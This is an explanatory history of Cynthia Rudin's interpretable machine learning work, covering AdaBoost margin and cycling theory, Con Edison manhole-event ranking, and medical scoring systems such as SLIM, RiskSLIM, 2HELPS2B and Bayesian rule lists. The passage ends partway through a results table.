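# Cynthia Rudin's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab: its history from Princeton, Columbia and MIT to Duke

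## Rudin's doctoral work on boosting at Princeton

The Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University builds predictive models whose reasoning people can follow. Its director, Cynthia Rudin, is a computer scientist and statistician. She earned a doctorate in applied and computational mathematics at Princeton in 2004, then worked as a postdoc at New York University and an associate research scientist at Columbia University. She joined the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2009 and later moved to Duke. Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box* dates that move to 2017.

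Rudin became interested in interpretable models partway through her career. Her doctorate was on boosting, which builds one accurate classifier by adding up many weak ones.

### Classifiers and black boxes

Machine learning means fitting a predictive model to past data. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as manholes that will catch fire next year and those that will not. It uses features, which are measured properties of a case, such as the number of cables in the manhole. An algorithm builds the classifier from past cases, called the training data. The test data are other cases not used to build it, and the error rate on them is the best guide to how well the classifier will work in use. A classifier that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, meaning that it fits accidental patterns in the training data.

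A person can follow how an interpretable model reaches each prediction, for example by adding up the points from three yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In Quanta Magazine's interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, Rudin says a model can instead be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is a trade secret. Duke University's *Shining a Light in a Black Box* gives the example of a program that may correctly recognize dogs in photographs while nobody can tell whether it relied on the ears, the nose or the collar.

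### How AdaBoost works

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, was the first practical boosting algorithm. It combines weak classifiers, which are rules that need only do slightly better than guessing. Such a rule might use a single feature, for example by predicting a fire in any manhole with more than ten cables. Each training example has a weight, and the weights add up to 1 and start out equal. The algorithm then runs in rounds of four steps each.

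1. Pick the weak classifier that does best on the weighted examples.
2. Compute its edge, r: the total weight of the examples it gets right, minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. Coin-tossing has an edge of 0, and a rule that is right on 80% of the weight has an edge of 0.6.
3. Give it the coefficient ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which sets how much its vote counts. An edge of 0.6 earns a coefficient of about 0.69. If the same weak classifier comes up again in a later round, the coefficients add.
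4. Reweight the examples. Divide the weight of each example it got wrong by 1−r, and the weight of each example it got right by 1+r. The hard examples gain weight, the easy ones lose it, and the total stays at 1.

At the end, the weak classifiers vote, each with its accumulated coefficient. The fourth step leaves exactly half of the total weight on the examples that the last weak classifier got wrong. That classifier's edge is then zero, so the next round has to use a different classifier.

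### The margin question

In *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv* (2006), Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies recount that AdaBoost came with a prescribed number of rounds because theory suggested that running more would cause overfitting. Experimenters ran more anyway, and often the test error did not rise. In 1998, Schapire, Freund and two colleagues offered the margin theory as an explanation.

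The margin of a training example is the sum of the coefficients of the weak classifiers that are right about it, minus the sum for those that are wrong, with all the coefficients scaled to add up to 1. A unanimous correct vote gives a margin of 1, and a bare correct majority gives a little over 0. The margin of the whole classifier is the smallest margin of any training example. Under the margin theory, a larger margin gives a better guarantee about error on new data.

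If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, a natural question is whether AdaBoost finds the largest possible margin. Nobody designed it to do so, since the algorithm is older than the theory. AdaBoost provably reduces the exponential loss, but a low loss is almost no guide to the size of the margin. If a classifier gets every training example right, however narrowly, multiplying all its coefficients by a huge number brings the loss close to zero and leaves the margin unchanged.

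*The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) describes what was then puzzling evidence about the algorithm. Schapire and colleagues had proved that AdaBoost reaches at least half of the maximum margin, and numerical experiments suggested that it reached all of it in the long run. But algorithms that other researchers had built to maximize the margin directly tended to do worse than AdaBoost on new data in controlled tests, which was hard to explain if AdaBoost was just a slow way of maximizing the margin.

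### Cycles in the weights

Rudin came to the field through Vapnik's book on statistical learning theory. In *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, an episode of the podcast Stats + Stories, she recalls being taken with the idea that these people could predict the future. Her advisers at Princeton were Schapire and the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies. According to Duke Magazine, Schapire gave her the problem of why AdaBoost worked so well, which the magazine describes as unsolved for close to a decade. The narrower question about margins can hardly be older than the 1998 theory. Her resulting thesis is titled "Boosting, Margins, and Dynamics".

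The usual way to prove that an algorithm reaches some goal is to show that every round brings it closer. This doesn't work for AdaBoost, because the margin can fall from one round to the next. Rudin studied the weights instead. The reweighting rule turns one list of weights directly into the next, so AdaBoost is a dynamical system, a fixed rule applied repeatedly to its own output, and mathematicians have tools for analyzing those. When some combination of the weak classifiers gets every training example right, the best edge is always above zero, so step 4 always changes the weights. They therefore never settle on fixed values, and the most regular pattern they can follow is a repeating cycle.

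Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2003), in *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, reported the first such cycles, and the journal article of the following year worked them out in full. The simplest case has three training examples and three weak classifiers, with classifier 1 wrong only on example 1, classifier 2 only on example 2 and classifier 3 only on example 3. All three tie in the first round, so suppose that AdaBoost starts with classifier 1 and, at the next tie, takes classifier 2. The arithmetic then runs like this:

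| Round | Weights on examples 1, 2, 3 | Weak classifier picked | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.500, 0.167 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.500, 0.188, 0.313 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | 3 | 0.615 |

By the sixth round, the three weights are clearly approaching 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191, with these values moving from one example to the next each round. The edge settles at (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618, the golden ratio minus one. A round that starts with weights of 0.191, 0.309 and 0.5 confirms that this is a true cycle. Classifier 1 has the best edge, 1 − 2 × 0.191 = 0.618. Dividing 0.191 by 0.382 gives 0.5, and dividing the other two weights by 1.618 gives 0.191 and 0.309, so the same three weights return, each shifted by one example.

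Since the edge is the same in every round of the cycle, the three weak classifiers end up with equal shares of the vote. Two of them classify each example correctly and one gets it wrong, so every example has a margin of 1/3. AdaBoost does find the maximum margin in this case, because an example's margin is 1 minus twice the share of the classifier that gets it wrong, and at least one of the three shares must be 1/3 or more.

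Rudin and colleagues also proved that AdaBoost must end up in one of exactly two stable cycles in this case, one for each order of going through the classifiers. Each round shrinks any deviation from the cycle to less than half its size. More generally, they proved that whenever AdaBoost cycles, the examples that keep any weight all share the same smallest margin, and the weight on the rest shrinks to zero.

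### The counterexample

The 2004 article uses a table of eight examples and eight weak classifiers to show that AdaBoost can miss the maximum margin. Classifier 1 is wrong on examples 1 and 2, classifier 2 on examples 3, 4 and 5, and classifier 3 on examples 6 and 7, while all three are right on example 8. For these three classifiers, each group of misclassified examples behaves like a single example, so the problem reduces to the three-example case.

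If AdaBoost starts with equal weights and picks classifier 1 in the opening tie, it enters the cycle above (given suitable choices at a few later ties) and never picks the other five classifiers again. The largest edge any of those five reaches is about 0.603, below the 0.618 it would have to beat. AdaBoost's margin therefore stays at 1/3, although a vote among all eight classifiers, with coefficients in the proportions 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, would give every example a margin of 3/8.

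AdaBoost therefore does not always reach the best margin, although from some other starting weights it settles into a cycle that does so on the same table. It is less clear how often the bad cycles occur in real data. Rudin and colleagues suspected that they might be less rare than one would expect, since many large problems shrink to small ones once the easy examples lose their weight. They also confirmed a conjecture by Gunnar Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth, first proved in the 2003 paper, about a looser AdaBoost that accepts any good enough weak classifier instead of always using the best. On one table of four examples and five classifiers, the strict version reaches the maximum margin of 1/2, while the loose version can get stuck at 1/3.

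Rudin moved to New York University, where she held a National Science Foundation fellowship and worked at the Center for Neural Science and the Courant Institute, before she and her coauthors published a result on how far AdaBoost's margin can fall below the maximum. The margin is awkward to handle because it is a minimum over many examples, so *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2007) replaced it with a smooth approximation that can be studied with calculus. Rätsch and Warmuth had shown that if the best possible margin is ρ, AdaBoost always achieves at least −ln(1−ρ²) / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), which is about 0.26 when ρ is 0.5. The 2007 article proves that this bound cannot be raised for the loose version of AdaBoost, which can come arbitrarily close to it. The article also presents two new boosting algorithms that reach the maximum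 margin quickly.

The minimum margin matters for accuracy on new data, but it does not fully explain it. In their 2006 paper, Rudin and colleagues ran AdaBoost nine times on one artificial dataset with 300 training examples, and in eight of the runs they steered it toward a chosen margin by controlling the edges. The larger the margin, the lower the error on 10,000 test examples. Other algorithms, however, had produced larger margins than AdaBoost but worse results. Reyzin and Schapire re-examined the best-known case in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* and found that the rival algorithm had used more complex weak classifiers. When they controlled for complexity, the rival still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on the examples overall and generally did better on test data.

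### Whether AdaBoost always cycles

Almost every small random table that Rudin and her advisers tried in the thesis work led to a cycle, but the behavior on one was very odd. In one run on it, AdaBoost repeated a pattern of 14 rounds for a long stretch, left it after round 9,381, and seemed to settle back into it only after more than 13,000 rounds. The thesis work left open whether this was just a slow approach to a cycle or whether AdaBoost can go on forever without repeating. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012), in *Open Problem*, put the question to other theorists at a conference on learning theory.

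The question stayed open until *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) showed that AdaBoost does not always cycle. The counterexample joins two small AdaBoost problems into one with 2,500 training examples. Each round's update goes to one of the two parts, and over a long run the fraction of rounds that go to a given part approaches an irrational number. In a finite cycle that fraction would be a ratio of whole numbers, so there is no cycle. The weights start out equal, and the result holds however ties are broken.

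Language models did much of the mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key arguments and Claude Opus 4.6 criticized successive versions, while Wang chose the directions and verified the final solution. The 2004 article also raised the question of how large a table would have to be for AdaBoost to keep running without cycling. A table of 2,500 examples is now known to be enough, though a much smaller one may do.

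### Leaving theory

All of this work concerned where the algorithm converges and how fast. It did not address whether people could read the resulting classifier, and boosting usually makes classifiers that are hard to read. Each run in the 2006 experiment lasted 3,000 rounds and drew on 1,600 weak classifiers. A person can understand any one of those rules, but a weighted sum of hundreds of them is hard to follow. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that she knew nothing about interpretability before the Columbia project with the power company Con Edison, because nobody taught it.

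Rudin liked the idea in Vapnik's book that an algorithm learns better when one limits what it can learn. This may hint at her later work on interpretable models, but the limit is statistical, and a model can satisfy it and still be unreadable.

Rudin told Duke Magazine in 2022 that she left theory because she wanted to work with doctors, power grid engineers, and "people who really can impact the world." By then she had been working with both doctors and engineers for years, so her account may make the decision sound simpler than it was. She also did not drop boosting at once. The lecture archive VideoLectures, on its page *Cynthia Rudin*, has a talk on AdaBoost's rate of convergence posted as late as 2011, and the ranking algorithm she applied to New York's manholes grew out of boosting.

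## Predicting manhole fires with Con Edison at Columbia

Con Edison, the power company for New York City, has about 51,000 manholes in Manhattan, counting the access points it calls service boxes. Crews use them to reach the low-voltage cables under the streets. At least 5% of these cables date from before 1930. A cable's insulation can decay for months or years and then ignite, which may cause a smoking manhole, a fire, or an explosion that throws a heavy iron cover several stories into the air. Science News reported in 2010 that Manhattan had a few hundred serious events a year.

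Con Edison used to make repairs only after something had failed. In 2004 it began inspecting manholes ahead of time. Since a full round of inspections can take five years, it needed to know which manholes to open first.

### Feeders and manholes

The manhole project was part of a wider collaboration between Con Edison and Columbia, which also began in 2004. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012) trace the collaboration to a hypothesis at the company in the late 1990s that old records could predict failures. The early work dealt with feeders, the high-voltage cables that run along the avenues and supply the local network. Rudin did not co-write a 2006 paper on that work.

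Feeders were the easier case because there are only about 1,000 of them and sensors monitor them in real time. From July 2008, the feeder system produced a new ranking every four hours, and about 60% of failures occurred in the 15% of feeders it ranked most at risk.

Rudin led the work on manholes. It began in 2006, according to *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014).

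### Trouble tickets

The fullest record of past events was about 61,000 "trouble tickets" from ten years in Manhattan. Dispatchers typed these while directing crews, and each used a personal shorthand. They mixed notes about smoke and burned cable with notes about where the truck had parked, and they spelled "service box" in at least 38 ways. The Columbia team could not read the tickets at first and did not trust them.

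To learn from the tickets, the team had to work out how serious each event was. They first relied on each ticket's trouble code, such as MHF for a manhole fire. Several Con Edison engineers then labeled a set of tickets by hand, and Rudin and colleagues report that the codes did not agree with the engineers' labels. The team therefore used the tickets' contents to sort them into serious events, possible precursors and irrelevant tickets. Useful clues included the length of a ticket, phrases such as "smoking lightly", and any mention of cable sizes, which meant a crew had replaced a cable.

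The team also had to find out which manhole each ticket was about. Dispatchers mistyped manhole numbers, and two manholes could share a number. The team corrected street addresses with entries such as "GREENWHICH ST", looked up the address on each ticket, and accepted a manhole number only if that manhole lay within 200 meters of the address.

The cable records, which came from the accounting department, were also messy. A direct match linked only about half of them to manholes. The team raised this to about three-quarters by correcting spelling and using the limited length of a cable to choose between possible matches. About 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, so the team looked for more errors.

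### From warning signs to hotspots

Con Edison's engineers expected short-term warning signs, such as flickering lights or a burned-out cable, that might precede a fire by up to a couple of months. The team started with a window of about 60 days but had no success. Even if they knew a manhole would have a second event within 60 days of the first, they could not tell when in that period it would come.

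Another idea, from Steve Ierome, the most experienced engineer on the project, did much better. He thought that a manhole with a history of trouble, even minor trouble, was more likely to have a serious event later, because the trouble was a sign of a weakness in the surrounding network. The team called this the "hotspot" theory. It suits a slow process like the decay of insulation, and it led them to predict a year ahead. To rank manholes for 2010, for example, the algorithm would learn how records from before 2009 related to events in 2009, then apply the same relationship to records from before 2010.

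The final Manhattan model, which Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues published in *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (2010), used just seven features. It multiplied each feature by a coefficient and added the results, so an engineer could check the sum by hand.

### The P-Norm Push

Accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare. If one manhole in 100 has an event, a model that predicts no events is 99% accurate. Con Edison also needed an ordered list, so the team used supervised ranking, which learns from past outcomes to order manholes by risk. Search engines already used such methods to rank web pages.

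Rudin's own ranking algorithm, the P-Norm Push, chose the coefficients. It looks at pairs of manholes in the training data: manhole i, which had a serious event, and manhole k, which did not. If f(x) is the score that the model gives a manhole with features x, the algorithm makes this quantity as small as possible:

R_p = Σ_k ( Σ_i e^(−[f(x_i) − f(x_k)]) )^p

The exponential is close to 0 when the manhole with the event scores far above the quiet one. It is 1 when they tie, and it grows quickly as the quiet one scores higher. The inner sum is the penalty for one quiet manhole, and it is large if that manhole outranks many that went on to have events. The algorithm raises each penalty to the power p and adds the results.

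The choice of p determines how much the top of the list matters. Suppose one model gives two quiet manholes penalties of 4 and 1, and another gives them 3 and 3. With p = 1 the totals are 5 and 6, so the first model is better because its total is lower. With p = 4 the totals are 257 and 162, so the second is better, because the first ranks a quiet manhole too near the top. Con Edison could inspect only so many manholes in a year, so a mistake near the top wasted a crew's time, while one near the bottom hardly mattered. With p = 1 the formula is the same as that of RankBoost, a boosting algorithm for ranking, so the method stayed close to Rudin's doctoral work.

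### Blind tests

Con Edison tested the rankings by keeping recent events from the team and then checking where on the list they fell.

| Test | Part of the ranked list | Event sites found there | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Top 5,000 of about 51,000 | 9 of 44 | 4.3 |
| Bronx, 2009 events | Top 2,721 of 27,212 (10%) | 8 of 18 | 1.8 |
| Bronx, 2009 events | Top 5,442 of 27,212 (20%) | 10 of 18 | 3.6 |

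These samples are very small. A randomly ordered list would do at least as well as the Manhattan one about once in 40 tries, which is encouraging but not conclusive. It would match or beat the top tenth of the Bronx list only about once in 6,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for that result. The size of the advantage is still uncertain because there were only 18 events. Over many years, such a list could plausibly catch anywhere from about 20% to 70% of events in its top tenth. The second tenth of the Bronx list held only two more events, about as many as expected by chance.

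Chance is also a weak baseline. A list sorted by the number of past tickets or cables would have been a stronger one, and would have shown how much the learning algorithm added to the hotspot theory. The team did find evidence that relying on cable age alone was not the best strategy.

According to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report on a lecture by Rudin, Con Edison could have cut manhole events by up to 44% by acting on the top 10% of the list. That matches the Bronx result of eight events out of 18, which comes from a single borough in a single year, and it assumes that crews would have prevented all eight.

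### Report cards for manholes

A ranked list gives engineers no reason to believe it, so the team built a tool that produced a full report on any manhole, which Con Edison's staff nicknamed the "report card". Before that, looking into a single manhole took days and still left gaps.

Rudin and colleagues print a profile of a service box in Chinatown, with the identifying details changed. It lists 14 tickets from 1996 to 2009, ten of them for events in which the box was the source of the trouble. Crews inspected the box five times and found something to repair on four of those visits. Its cables date from as early as 1931 and as late as 2004. An engineer could quickly see from the profile why such a box might rank high, or notice that a ticket belonged to another manhole and that the rank was wrong.

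Errors of that kind collect at the top of a ranking because a manhole wrongly matched to a few events that happened elsewhere looks especially dangerous. Enough of these errors can make the top of the list worthless. The sample report shows the records behind a prediction but not how many points each feature added to the score. Engineers used it more to check the model against their own judgment than to follow how it calculated the score.

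### Follow-up from MIT

After moving to MIT, Rudin kept working on the grid with Columbia and Con Edison. By 2010 the company was using the Manhattan rankings to help prioritize inspections and repairs, and the team had also produced rankings for Brooklyn and the Bronx.

The 2014 paper examined the effect of the maintenance. Con Edison could not leave dangerous manholes unrepaired for an experiment, so the team compared manholes that had received urgent repairs with similar ones that had not. Among the 5,000 manholes that the model ranked as most vulnerable, events were 25% less likely after such repairs. This kind of matching can miss unrecorded differences between the manholes.

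Con Edison was also replacing solid manhole covers with vented ones, which let gas escape before it explodes. The yearly chance of a serious event at a manhole fell from 1.58% before the change to 0.74% after it, though the new covers may not account for the whole drop, because inspections and repairs were going on during the same years. A vented cover also seemed to cut the risk at neighboring manholes by about 20%. The team therefore calculated the smallest set of covers to replace so that at least one of any two directly connected manholes would have a vent. By their count, this spared the company 15,865 immediate replacements in Manhattan.

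Short-term prediction came back too. Ierome had believed in it from the start, and with much cleaner data the team built a second model in which the risk at a manhole jumps after an event and then fades, and drops after an inspection and then creeps back up. They describe its short-term predictions as reasonably accurate. It also let them simulate inspection policies over 20 years. Inspecting every four years instead of every six would prevent about 100 events a year, at the price of about 4,000 more inspections. (The paper prints the two intervals the other way round, but its own finding is that more inspections mean fewer events.)

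In 2013 the project won the Innovative Applications in Analytics Award from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The society's page *Cynthia Rudin* lists twelve winners, six of whom worked for Con Edison.

### Rudin's account and the papers

Rudin has often said this project is the reason she turned to interpretable models. Her fullest account is in an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She says she first tried a black box, which was "a disaster" and led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models, which the engineers could understand and help correct, and accuracy "got much better than the black boxes ever hoped to get."

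Her earlier accounts make different claims about accuracy. In Kingery's article *Faculty Cynthia Rudin Wins $1 Million Artificial Intelligence Prize, A ‘New Nobel’*, published by Duke in October 2021, she says that simple classical statistics gave more accuracy than newer methods. The abstract of a talk that December, on the page *Cynthia Rudin*, cites the manholes as an example when discussing interpretable models that are often as accurate as black boxes. According to the 2022 lecture report, the team tried everything from the most basic models to the most powerful and found no difference in performance.

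These versions can be reconciled if they compare different things. Simple and complex models may have done about equally well on the same data. The large gain in the 2026 version would then come from correcting the data, since that version compares simple models after the corrections with black boxes before them. A black box might have improved just as much on the corrected data. But the engineers would have had more trouble finding the errors with one, which is the stronger part of Rudin's argument. She made this point in 2021, crediting "the interpretability in the process" for the better predictions.

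Rudin told both Stats + Stories and Quanta Magazine that the team showed Con Edison a model that relied on the number of neutral cables, which normally carry no current, in a manhole, and that the engineers said at once that something was wrong. Rudin and colleagues explained the error in 2012. The cable records were a recent snapshot, and crews often added neutral cables when they repaired a manhole after a serious event. A high proportion of neutral cables was therefore a sign that an event had already happened, so the model was partly detecting past events from the repairs that followed them.

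On the podcast, Rudin gives this episode as her reason for giving up black boxes in high-stakes work. But the team could see that the model relied on neutral cables, so it was not a black box in at least that respect. They corrected the model because they could see this, which means the episode doesn't show how a black box performed.

The papers from the time mostly emphasize data. The 2010 paper credits better labels and better data for the improvement in the rankings. It also reports that the P-Norm Push beat pruned decision trees and support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest gap. This is the closest the main grid papers come to a comparison with black boxes, but it is a limited one. A pruned tree is fairly easy to read, and a support vector machine can be a black box or a plain weighted sum, depending on its form. The P-Norm Push also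 had an advantage unrelated to simplicity, because it directly optimized the top of the list.

In 2012, Rudin and colleagues went further and said the choice of algorithm was not the main reason for success. With well-constructed features and labels, they wrote, "any reasonable algorithm will perform well". That is consistent with any method failing on the raw data, but hard to reconcile with black boxes failing because they were black boxes. The feeder system also supports this reading, because it worked using a support vector machine with about 300 features. However, its score seems to have been a weighted sum too, since the team could work out how much each group of features contributed.

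The same 2012 paper contains an argument for interpretability. The team wanted features that meant something to engineers, so that experts could troubleshoot the model and managers could trust it. They criticized other power engineering researchers for using neural networks that nobody could interpret. Rudin and her coauthors were already making this argument by April 2011, when the journal accepted the paper. Rudin told Quanta that she did not know at the time that she was doing interpretable machine learning, which may be true of the project's first years and of the name.

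By 2014 the team was writing that black box models were "not useful nor convincing" for data this complex. Their own system was less simple than that suggests. It sorted the trouble tickets with a support vector machine that used roughly 5,000 to 7,000 variables in Manhattan and up to 15,000 in Brooklyn, many of which only recorded whether a particular word was present. The team had also developed hundreds of features for the ranking model, so the "tiny models" that Rudin described to Quanta fit the seven-feature version of 2010 much better than later versions. In 2014 the engineers could still use the report cards to check the records behind any prediction.

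## Interpretable models for doctors and police at MIT

Rudin moved to MIT Sloan in 2009 and set up the Prediction Analysis Lab there. Her profile on the course website edX, *Cynthia Rudin*, also links her to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Berk Ustun, a student in electrical engineering and computer science, worked with her on point scores for doctors to use. Another student, Tong Wang, worked on crime patterns with Daniel Wagner and Rich Sevieri of the Cambridge Police Department. Benjamin Letham, also at MIT, developed lists of if-then rules with Rudin, Tyler McCormick of the University of Washington and David Madigan of Columbia.

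The report cards at Con Edison had helped engineers check one particular ranking, but the MIT group wanted general algorithms whose output people could read from the start. Interviewed for Carter's (2015) *2015 Best 40 Under 40 Professors*, Rudin named interpretable models as her proudest achievement. She said they were small enough to fit on an index card but that "it takes a lot of math and computation to solve for them."

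Rudin told *Duke Magazine* that people did not think the field was important. According to the magazine, machine learning journals focused on accuracy and had no section for her papers. The magazine dates this to the first decade of the century, although the lab's main papers on interpretable models appeared from 2013 onward. By then she had outlets for her work. The lab's stroke model was published in a statistics journal, and she co-edited a special issue of *Machine Learning* on science and society.

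### Scoring systems

Doctors already used models that fit on an index card. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% for a total of 0 to 18.2% for a total of 6.

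A panel of experts chose those points. The makers of SAPS II, a score for intensive care, used data instead, multiplying the fitted coefficients by ten and rounding them. Rounding can hide a patient's risk. If three risk factors each have a coefficient of 0.4 just before rounding, all three round to 0, and a patient with all of them gets no points for them.

Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, introduced a method called SLIM that searches for the best whole-number points directly. In its later form, it makes this total as small as possible:

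(share of training cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring minus signs)

Every feature's points must be a whole number in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. The constant C₀ is the penalty for each feature used. If it is 0.01, SLIM includes a feature only if doing so corrects more than 1% of the training cases. The constant ε is small enough that it only breaks ties, for example in favor of giving two features 1 point each instead of 2 points each. With 33 features there are more than 10⁴³ possible scoring systems, so SLIM uses integer programming, which can rule out large groups of them without checking each one.

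Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, used it to screen for sleep apnea with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital. They had records of 1,922 patients, 76.9% of whom had the condition. The doctors set three requirements:

- The score should catch as many cases as possible while wrongly flagging at most 20% of patients without apnea.
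- It should use at most five features, so that other doctors could understand it quickly.
- It should agree with established medical knowledge. High blood pressure, for example, could not lower the predicted risk.

Each requirement became a constraint in the optimization. The resulting score gives 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 predicts apnea.

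In tests on patients not used in training, the score detected 61.4% of people with apnea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of the others, just over the limit. Only two of the eight rival methods could meet all three requirements, and the better one detected 44.2%. Methods that used 30 or more features detected up to 66% with a similar rate of false alarms, so the requirements lowered detection by a few percentage points.

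The doctors restated the score as a rule. For men, it predicts apnea if the patient is 60 or over, has high blood pressure or has a body mass index of at least 30. For women, it predicts apnea if the patient has an index of at least 40 and is also 60 or over or has high blood pressure. The paper presents this rule as an explanation of the score, but the rule is not quite right. A woman of 60 with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the score predicts apnea whatever her weight. People can misdescribe even a five-feature model, though anyone can find the mistake by adding up the points.

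### From yes or no to a risk

SLIM gives only a yes or a no, but doctors treating critically ill patients needed a probability to decide how long to monitor each patient for seizures. In the University of Wisconsin's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*, neurologist Aaron Struck explains that more than 75% of these seizures cannot be detected by watching the patient. Doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, but long recordings tie up equipment and trained staff.

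Ustun and Rudin (2016) adapted SLIM to this kind of problem in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. Their method, RiskSLIM, replaces the count of misclassified cases with a penalty that grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. It converts a total score s, which includes a fixed starting value, into a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The new penalty is a curve, which makes the search harder. RiskSLIM approximates the curve with flat pieces, adding more of them during a single search. Earlier methods of this type had to solve a whole integer program after each addition, and they stalled as the programs got harder.

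When the search finishes, it also proves that no other score meeting the same requirements does better on the training data by the chosen measure. If the best score is still poor, the doctors know their requirements are too strict for the data and can try relaxing one.

SLIM, the rule lists and the crime work began at MIT. RiskSLIM dates from around the time of Rudin's move, and a later version of the paper lists her at Duke and Ustun at Harvard. The seizure score came out after the move, in December 2017.

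### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Struck led the seizure study, and Ustun and Rudin were among his coauthors. The name of the score, 2HELPS2B, is a reminder of its six items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| 2H: any rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second) | 1 |
| E: sporadic epileptiform discharges, which are isolated abnormal spikes | 1 |
| L: certain repeating patterns, mostly on one side of the brain | 1 |
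| P: "plus" features, meaning extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S: an earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B: brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours for each total:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows discharges repeating once a second on one side of the brain. The seizure and the discharges earn one point each, but the pattern is too slow for the 2H point. The total of 2 means a risk of 27%, and the recommendation is at least 24 hours of monitoring. A brief rhythmic burst on the EEG would raise the total to 4 and the risk to 73%. The whole table follows from RiskSLIM's formula with a starting value of −3. For a total of 4, 4 − 3 = 1, and 1/(1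 + e^(−1)) is 0.73.

The team developed the score from 5,427 EEG sessions at three hospitals. The Hospitalist reported an AUC of 0.821. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who later has the event above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted risks differed from the actual rates by 2.7 percentage points on average.

A validation study followed in 2020. It covered 2,111 patients and found an average gap of 4.0 points, according to Vera Health's *2HELPS2B Score*. The study also linked the total score to monitoring time. One hour is enough for a total of 0 and 12 hours for a total of 1, while higher totals need at least 24 hours.

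*Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports that the score had an AUC of 0.81 in a separate test. A combination of EEG and clinical factors had an AUC only slightly higher, at 0.84, a difference small enough to be chance. Clinical factors alone reached 0.65. Using the score requires someone who can read an EEG, because five of its six items are EEG findings.

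Two projects that used the scoring systems also won the INFORMS Innovative Applications in Analytics Award. The 2016 award went to work on detecting cognitive decline, which included a SLIM score based on how patients draw a clock. The 2019 award went to the seizure work.

### Bayesian rule lists

A scoring system adds up its evidence. A rule list asks one question at a time and stops at the first yes. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built such a list as an alternative to CHADS₂. They used insurance records of 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. One of their lists reads:

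1. If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the stroke risk is 58.9%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke, it is 47.8%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a mini-stroke, it is 23.8%.
4. Otherwise, if a carotid artery is blocked or narrowed without tissue death, it is 15.8%.
5. Otherwise, if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, it is 16.0%.
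6. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, it is 4.6%.
7. Otherwise, it is 8.7%.

A 75-year-old whose only recorded problem is a mini-stroke passes the first two rules and stops at the third, with a risk of 23.8%.

The algorithm considered 4,148 features, including every drug and condition in the records. It first collected all the single conditions and pairs of conditions that held for at least 10% of patients, which left about 2,200 candidates for the "if" part of a rule. It then looked for lists that are probable given the data:

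P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

P(data | list) is high when the rules separate patients who had strokes from those who did not. P(list) is higher for short lists with few conditions per rule. The algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly tries moving, adding or removing a rule. It usually keeps changes that make the list more probable, but sometimes accepts others to avoid getting stuck. After 50,000 or more steps, it picks a highly probable list of typical length. The risk at each rule is (strokes + 1)/(patients + 2), counting only the patients who reach that rule and satisfy it.

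Letham and colleagues do not report requests from particular doctors. They took CHADS₂ as a guide to what doctors would accept and set the preference for short lists to get something similarly simple. Their AUC results compare the list with CHADS₂, its newer extension CHA₂DS₂-VASc and several machine learning methods:

| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
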